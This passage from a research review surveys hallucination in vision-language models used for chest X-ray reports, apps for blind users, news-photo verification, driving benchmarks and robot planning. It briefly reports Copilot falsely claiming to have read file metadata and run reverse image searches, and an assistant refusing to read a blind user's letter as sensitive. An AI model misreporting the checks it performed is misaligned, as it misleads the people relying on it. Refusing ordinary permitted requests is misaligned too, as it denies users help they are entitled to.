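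Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained a model called MAIRA-X on 2.4 million of the clinic's own chest X-ray studies. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed the model's reports alongside the original radiologist-written ones, with usable results for 561 studies. Critical errors appeared in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the originals. The model's reports left out at least one finding or device more often than the originals (12.7% compared with 8.0%), while errors within sentences, which include hallucinations, were about equally common (12.3% and 11.0%).

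A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a study with similarly small gaps. Reviewers found false findings in 11.3% of ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. (The count printed beside the 11.3% doesn't match it, so that figure is less certain.)

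Models specialised for medical images can still be inaccurate. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) tested the radiology model RadVLM on 3,000 chest X-ray studies. Its reports averaged only 0.251 out of 1 for how well their findings, and the relations between those findings, matched the reference reports. Omissions also lower this score, so it doesn't measure fabrication alone.

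Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose ones in *HalluCXR*. *Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on synthetic clinical photographs. Its scoring separates false findings from missed ones and ignores harmless variations of normal anatomy, which avoids two of the problems with *HalluCXR*'s overall rate. But interpreting photographs of patients is a different task from interpreting X-rays, where the model has to make sense of overlapping shadows.

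### Radiologists reading AI drafts

A fabricated finding in a draft report does no harm if the radiologist deletes it. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts in live use at a group of 12 hospitals. Radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-ray studies and took an average of 160 seconds per report, compared with 189 seconds before. They edited the drafts substantially. For chest X-rays, the typical number of word changes was about 31% of the draft's length.

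Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which ones had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections after signing were equally rare, with 16 before the drafts were introduced and 17 afterwards. These results are reassuring, but the study wasn't randomised and had too few corrections to tell us much about safety. Reliably detecting even a doubling of the correction rate would take about 18,000 reports in each group.

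The same study tested whether the drafts could identify urgent collapsed lungs. The system flagged 78 of 97,651 X-ray studies, and 22 of those flags were wrong. That is about one false flag per 4,400 studies, but more than a quarter of all flags, because urgent, unexpected collapsed lungs are so rare. The system also missed 9 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent flag, mostly ones the radiologist had described as small or uncertain. The doctors never saw these flags, so the study can't show how they would have responded.

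Radiologists might also stop checking drafts carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category. They thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82% to 46%. However, the experiment tested suggested categories rather than written drafts, and few real systems would be wrong so often.

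In a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, AI drafts cut reading times by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the radiologists also accepted more drafts without changes as the study went on, which the researchers interpret as growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were good or begun to check them less.

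*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used a design that could help distinguish these possibilities. It planted one to three errors in half of a set of simulated chest CT drafts before three readers worked on them. If readers accept more drafts over time but still catch the planted errors, their confidence is justified.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a Munich study of four commercial systems for reading chest X-rays. With these systems, some radiologists worked 6 to 17 seconds faster per case and most became more confident. But no system consistently improved their accuracy, and some systems led to more false findings.

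The most favourable result comes from Aidoc's preliminary study of its own product, covered in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The study included more than 20,000 X-rays and CT scans. Reviewers who didn't know which reports had started as AI drafts found clinically important discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written from drafts and 4.8% of those written without them. For CT scans the rates were 2.4% and 4.4%. The announcement doesn't separate invented findings from missed ones, and if radiologists used the drafts mainly for easier cases, that could explain some of the difference. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had given the chest X-ray tool a "breakthrough" designation in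 June. This can speed up a device's review but isn't an approval.

### Perceived harm and harm to patients

Evidence about harm is still mostly opinion. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey with 70 complete responses, collected in late 2024, in which 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage is a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents probably skipped those questions.

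The paper calls this a survey of clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 respondents were physicians. The others were mainly researchers, data analysts and engineers. The questions covered AI tools in general, not just those that interpret images, and respondents mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews (38 times) more often than in diagnosing patients (15 times). Of the 59 who rated the impact of the hallucinations they had encountered, 31 chose "low" or "none" and only 7 chose "high" or "very high". The survey shows that many users consider harm possible, but not whether harm has occurred or how often.

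A trial could directly measure how fabrications and omissions in AI drafts affect patients. Hospitals could randomly assign X-rays to radiologists working with or without AI drafts, then follow the patients for several months. The important outcomes would be unnecessary scans, drugs and procedures (such as chest tubes) caused by fabrications, and diagnoses and treatments delayed by omissions. Researchers would also need to keep the original drafts to tell whether a false finding in a signed report came from the model or the radiologist.

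If 1% of patients without drafts suffered a harmful error, such a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to reliably detect a rise to 1.5% among patients with drafts. Huang and colleagues collected more X-rays than that in about five months, so a large hospital group could probably run the trial.

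## Studies of use by blind people, fact-checkers, vehicles and robots

Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI use vision-language models to describe photographs for blind people and answer their questions. A blind person who photographs a pill bottle usually can't check the answer against the label. If the model describes a fork that isn't there, a sighted user will probably notice at once, but a blind user might find out only by reaching for it.

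### The Cornell diary study

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied how such an app performs in everyday life. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks each between October and December 2024. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. It described each photograph in one sentence and then answered any questions. The participants produced 551 diary entries, most with ratings of satisfaction and trust.

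The researchers gave each one-sentence description 3 points if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. The average was 2.91, and 45 of 550 descriptions (8%) contained at least one hallucination. In the group's earlier study, which used an older captioning program, the average was 1.96.

The answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. The table covers the 549 questions that someone could have answered from the photograph:

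| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete but with nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 4.0% |

In total, 22.2% of the responses contained false information. Among the 468 that attempted an answer, the share was 26%.

#### What kinds of error these were

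Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count any information without matching visual evidence as a hallucination, so few of their examples are object hallucinations in the narrow sense. The largest group of errors came from reading text. Participants asked 156 questions about text or graphics, and 54 of the answers contained something false, such as a medication dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg, a wrong cooking time or a wrong address. These 54 answers make up 44% of all false answers. Of the answers to other questions, 17% contained something false.

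In some of the remaining errors, the app misnamed a real object, such as when it described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light. In others, it gave the wrong location, which happened in about a third of the 21 questions about where something was. When one participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, the app said there was none, but a friend could see the mould. Missing something that is there is the opposite of an object hallucination, and in this case it is the more dangerous error. The closest example to an invented object is the app's claim that a printer had built-in braille markings.

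The study doesn't count absent objects separately, so we can't compare its 22.2% with a CHAIR or POPE score.

The app also declined the wrong questions. Nearly half of its refusals concerned text, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. It refused to read the details on one participant's letter but read out another's salary payments in full. When text was too unclear to read, it tended to answer confidently anyway.

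#### Trust

Participants rated their trust in 446 entries. The average was 3.76 out of 5, where 4 meant "trustworthy", and 26 entries (6%) got a 1 or a 2. These low ratings usually came from people who had found an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person.

This suggests that many errors went unnoticed, but the ratings are an indirect measure because each covers a whole entry, including the description, which was usually right. A more direct test would compare the ratings of entries with and without a false answer.

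One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers because they had so often been right. This is reasonable if the app is about equally reliable on everything, but a user can learn little about how well it reads medicine labels from a long run of accurate descriptions.

All the participants had used similar apps, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based only on the app. Beginners, or people without that warning, might check less.

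### Why the short answers were worse

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that longer answers contain more errors. Follow-up answers can be very short, such as a dose or a colour, yet they were wrong far more often than the descriptions.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the app's instructions limited each description to one sentence. The study therefore compared short descriptions, where the model chose what to mention, with answers to questions the user chose, rather than long answers with short ones. A model with only one sentence can stick to the largest and clearest things in the picture. Users typically asked about what the sentence had left out, such as the grams of sugar per serving or the order of the buttons above an aeroplane seat.

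Zheng and colleagues found something similar. When they told models what was in a picture and asked for other details, the models mentioned absent objects earlier in their answers. Both results fit the idea that models make more errors as they move from obvious details to less obvious ones, whether late in a long description or immediately in response to a question.

The limit of one sentence also made the descriptions look better, because a short description has fewer chances to include an error.

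Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first, that training on human ratings rewards answers that sound helpful over answers that admit uncertainty, is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The second, that models become less reliable as conversations get longer, can't explain much here because participants asked an average of only 1.7 questions per conversation. A better test would have the same model describe each photograph at length and then answer a separate question about every detail it mentioned.

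### How blind users notice errors

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) found in *Misfitting With AI* that blind people often check a model's answers with their other senses or ask a sighted person. They can confirm by touch that there is no fork beside a plate, but touch is little help in telling apart two almost identical medicine boxes, the example in sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*.

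Checking takes effort, so people don't check everything. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI. Whether they checked an answer depended on the situation, what was at stake, how easy the answer was to verify and how believable it sounded. Believability is a poor guide to object hallucinations if models invent objects that usually accompany the real ones, such as a fork beside a plate, because listeners will tend to expect those objects too.

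*SPICA* (2024) tested a system that lets blind people explore the objects in a video. The system used an object detector and a captioning program, not a single vision-language model. Participants noticed mistakes when an object's description didn't match the soundtrack or the description of the whole frame. They had trouble when the detector reported a silent object that the frame's description didn't mention.

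People can also be too suspicious. In *Describe Now* (2024), a study of AI descriptions for videos, one participant doubted a description that correctly mentioned a dog until the video itself mentioned one. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could make this problem worse, because it lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike.

Users also have to keep up with changes to the software. Tang et al. (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users, and their paper, *Everyday Uncertainty*, lists constantly changing capabilities as a difficulty alongside errors and hallucinations. A user who has learned which mistakes an app tends to make may have to learn them again after an update.

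#### Helping users decide what to check

A more selective warning would flag only the doubtful parts of an answer. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) collects several descriptions of the same image from different sources and shows users where they differ. If one description mentions a fork and three don't, the user has a reason to check whether the fork is there.

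Agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence, because Zheng and colleagues found that the same model often invents the same object in response to different requests. Different models may invent the same object less often, but they could still all associate forks with plates and report a fork that isn't there.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (October 2026) points out that some common explanations of AI output, such as a heatmap of the model's attention, are useless to people who can't see them. It also describes ImageExplorer, an earlier system that let people explore the parts of an image by touch. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors with it than with ordinary captions.

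An app could also warn users when its answers are uncertain. *AIDEN* (2025) describes an assistant tested with 28 participants and reports that neither this assistant nor existing commercial apps warned users in real time about low confidence. Such warnings would need a reliable measure of confidence. A model's stated confidence would be a poor one, because Qwen2-VL's stated confidence changed little when darkness made most of its answers wrong.

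#### Questions about things outside the picture

People who can't see what the camera is pointing at sometimes ask about things that aren't in the picture. They might ask where the door handle is while the camera faces a wall. This situation, which POPE's adversarial questions create artificially, is ordinary for blind users.

*VIABench* (July 2026), a test that uses videos collected from blind people, found that questions that didn't match a video could lead models to describe things that contradicted it. Commercial models were generally much less prone to this than freely downloadable ones. InternVL-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two of the better downloadable models in the test, still hallucinated severely.

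Photographs by blind people are also more often blurred or dark. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, who named hallucinations as one of its main limitations. According to the Cornell researchers' summary of that study, problems were common with blurred or dark photographs. Under the odds account, a model should rely most on its expectations when it is given photographs like these.

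A broader test, *EgoBlind*, has 5,311 questions about 1,392 first-person videos from blind and visually impaired people. The best of 16 models got close to 60% right, compared with 87.4% for humans. These scores count every kind of error, so they don't measure how often the models invented objects.

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight blind or low-vision people tried ChatGPT's live video feature in nine real-world scenarios. It handled simple questions about still scenes well but struggled when people were moving and needed directions. Its hallucinations and tendency to agree with users confused participants and made them distrust it.

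When someone acts on a description, wrong directions may matter more than invented objects. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes a comparison in which people wearing smart glasses reached for objects. A system running locally was faster and less likely to give wrong directions than a vision-language model in the cloud. According to the survey, a hallucination about a crossing signal, an obstacle or a dose of medicine could cause physical harm.

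### Verifying news photographs

Fact-checkers can see the picture, so they can easily reject an invented object. They are more likely to be misled about things the picture doesn't show, such as who took it and when.

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven models on ten photographs by professional photojournalists, as reported in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). It asked the models to determine whether each photograph was real and to identify its location, date and source. An answer counted as a success only if the location, date and photographer were all correct.

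Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) met that standard. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. If each model gave 40 answers, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct ones, and the other six models gave about three in total.

Most of the errors that CJR describes aren't object hallucinations. In a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Grok correctly read "Venice Beach" on a person's shirt but wrongly concluded that the floods were in Venice, Italy. Most of the models also misidentified a real person, mistaking Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, which led to the wrong date and photographer.

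The models usually described a picture in words and searched the web for those words. This can lead to the wrong photograph even when the description is accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini-high attributed a picture of an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco to the shelling of Ukrainian cities. A description such as "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both that picture and one from Kharkiv. A reverse image search avoids this problem by comparing the pictures themselves, provided the photograph is already online.

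Other answers contained inventions, but mainly about how the images were checked. Microsoft's Copilot said that a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and that "John Smith" had taken it. It claimed to have read the file's metadata, which didn't exist, and to have used three reverse image search tools. The cathedral is arguably an object hallucination, which anyone could catch by looking at the photograph, but the false account of the checks is harder to catch without repeating them.

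Every model also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. The test included no fakes, so the results show false alarms but not how well the models detect fakes.

The Tow Center still sees some use for the models as a source of clues. Most of them could read out-of-focus signs in a picture of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact location. A trained fact-checker can follow up such a clue and discard it if it is wrong.

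### Driving with damaged or missing images

Some developers want vision-language models to explain or choose a car's actions. An explanation is useful only if it reflects what the cameras recorded. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about images recorded on real roads. They used clear images, completely black images, and images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, snow, motion blur and camera failure, but did not use the answers to control a car.

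The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a car or pedestrian was moving. Each question had three options:

| | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

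GPT-4o did as well with black images as with clear ones. The questions contained some clues, namely which camera had recorded the object and where it was in the image. A model can guess from these clues and from the fact that most traffic goes straight. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was the right answer to about 79% of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers to reduce this problem.

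They may not have removed it from the questions in the table. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the images showed, and the 13B version got 50% right. If the 13B version gave that answer every time, "going ahead" must have been correct for half the questions. A model could then score 50% without using the images, only nine points below GPT-4o's 59%.

The models whose accuracy fell sharply may have behaved better. Random guessing would get about 33% right, and Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored well below that with black images. They may have often declined to answer, which the test would count as wrong. A model that declined to answer without a picture would then appear less robust than one that kept its accuracy.

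GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions when it was shown black images. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers for coherence as well as correctness. An answer can score well without describing the road in the picture, because advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any road. Dolphins, a model specialised for driving, averaged 61 out of 100 for planning with black images and 53 with clear ones.

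#### Whether models notice the damage

The researchers also tested whether models could detect that an image was damaged. When the question didn't mention the damage, the models usually answered as if the image were undamaged. Mentioning it, as in "on a snowy day", lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. Many models' answers became more uncertain, and some models replied that they couldn't tell how the object was moving.

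LLaVA-1.5-13B could identify blur caused by motion or zooming about 80% of the time when asked directly, but it still gave its usual answer to questions about traffic. This suggests, as does the work on abstention, that recognising a bad image and declining to answer are separate abilities. A car's software could ask the model about image quality first and act on the reply, instead of relying on it to report the problem unprompted.

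DriveBench is better evidence of models answering without using the image than of models hallucinating objects. A model that describes a car in a black image is hallucinating an object, but the accuracy figures measure only whether it chose the right movement. The questions also use still images, while people and cars normally have a continuous view of the road. Xie and colleagues removed many questions that depended on movement over time and favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer, which may have inflated GPT-4o's results with clear images.

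### Robots asked to use absent objects

A robot told to "put the knives in the dishwasher" in a kitchen without one should say that it can't. If it hallucinates a dishwasher, it might put the knives in an empty cupboard. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on mismatches like this, using 2,574 prompts based on two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

In the main test, the models received a written list of the objects in the scene instead of images, and had to turn an instruction into formal goals, such as the soap being inside the washing machine. The list was accurate, so poor vision can't explain the errors.

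The researchers changed the prompts in four ways. They added an absent object to the instruction, removed an object that the task needed, replaced the names of objects with synonyms, or swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one. The table shows the share of objects in the models' goals that weren't in the scene, for three of these changes in VirtualHome:

| Model | Original prompt | Absent object added to instruction | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
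|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The larger models mostly ignored an irrelevant extra object but did much worse when the task was impossible. Reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share in unrelated scenes was 36.0% with reasoning on and 18.4% with it off. Newer versions have replaced all of these commercial models.

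*HEAL* reports that its prompts raised hallucination rates up to 40-fold, but that figure depends heavily on how low the original rate was. GPT-4o's rate rose about 37-fold, from 1.0% to 36.8%. The rate for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 only roughly tripled, from 19.7% to 57.1%, but it ended up higher than GPT-4o's.

Some of the errors are also less serious than they sound. One instruction was for the robot to shelve some books without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. The model set a goal of not touching the printer, which counted as a hallucination but would do no harm. A model was also marked wrong for using a synonym, such as "bucket" when the word on the list was "pail". That could confuse the robot's software, but the model hadn't invented an object.

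#### Safe plans and unsafe substitutes

A plan can be dangerous even if every object in it exists. Instructed to turn on a washing machine in a scene with only a bathroom and a shower, one model planned to turn on the shower. In another case, a model detected that there was no cat to pick up, then set a goal of picking up trousers instead. A hallucination score would count both plans as error-free.

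Feedback reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them. Chakraborty and colleagues told three of the smaller models exactly which objects in their plans were absent and asked them to try again. In unrelated scenes, the share of absent objects that the plans mentioned fell from 66–71% to 25–42%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash explicitly refused any impossible tasks, and it did so inconsistently.

A smaller test used images, with instructions that mentioned an absent object. The figures are the share of these objects that appeared in the models' goals:

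| Model | Image only | Written list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama-11B-Vision | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |

Replacing the image with an accurate list reduced the errors by only two to five points, so most of the errors seem to come from following the instruction rather than from failing to recognize what was in the room. Giving the models both the image and the list worked better than giving them either one alone.

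#### A trial with a real robot

Song and colleagues, whose measure of scattered attention came up earlier, also tested a four-legged robot in real rooms. LLaVA-1.5-7B looked at the robot's camera image and named a target. A separate object detector then located the target, and the robot's other sensors helped it plan a path. The researchers compared the ordinary model with a version that adjusted its attention whenever it was scattered:

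| Task | Version | Success rate | Targets per run not found in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Ordinary | 66.7% | 0.92 |
| One target | Adjusted | 91.7% | 0.25 |
| Two targets | Ordinary | 41.7% | 1.58 |
| Two targets | Adjusted | 75.0% | 0.63 |

The ordinary model proposed nearly one unsupported target per run, even when the task had only one goal. The robot needed a location from the detector before it could set off, so an invented target tended to waste time on further exploration instead of sending the robot to an object that wasn't there. The detector can also miss real objects, so some of the targets it couldn't find may have been present.

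Each success rate may be based on only 12 results. The researchers ran 12 versions of each task ten times, which should give 120 results per row, but all four rates are exact twelfths (8, 11, 5 and 9 out of 12). That would be very unlikely with 120 separate results. If they scored each version only once, the improvement from 8 to 11 successes could easily be due to chance.

The adjustment also made the model name fewer real objects. In a separate test on photographs, it reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.9% to 24.2%, but the share of real objects named fell from 78.1% to 68.2%. With a slightly stronger setting, only 2.6% of captions mentioned an absent object, but the share of real objects named fell to 37.8%, so a robot using that setting would often fail to mention real objects.
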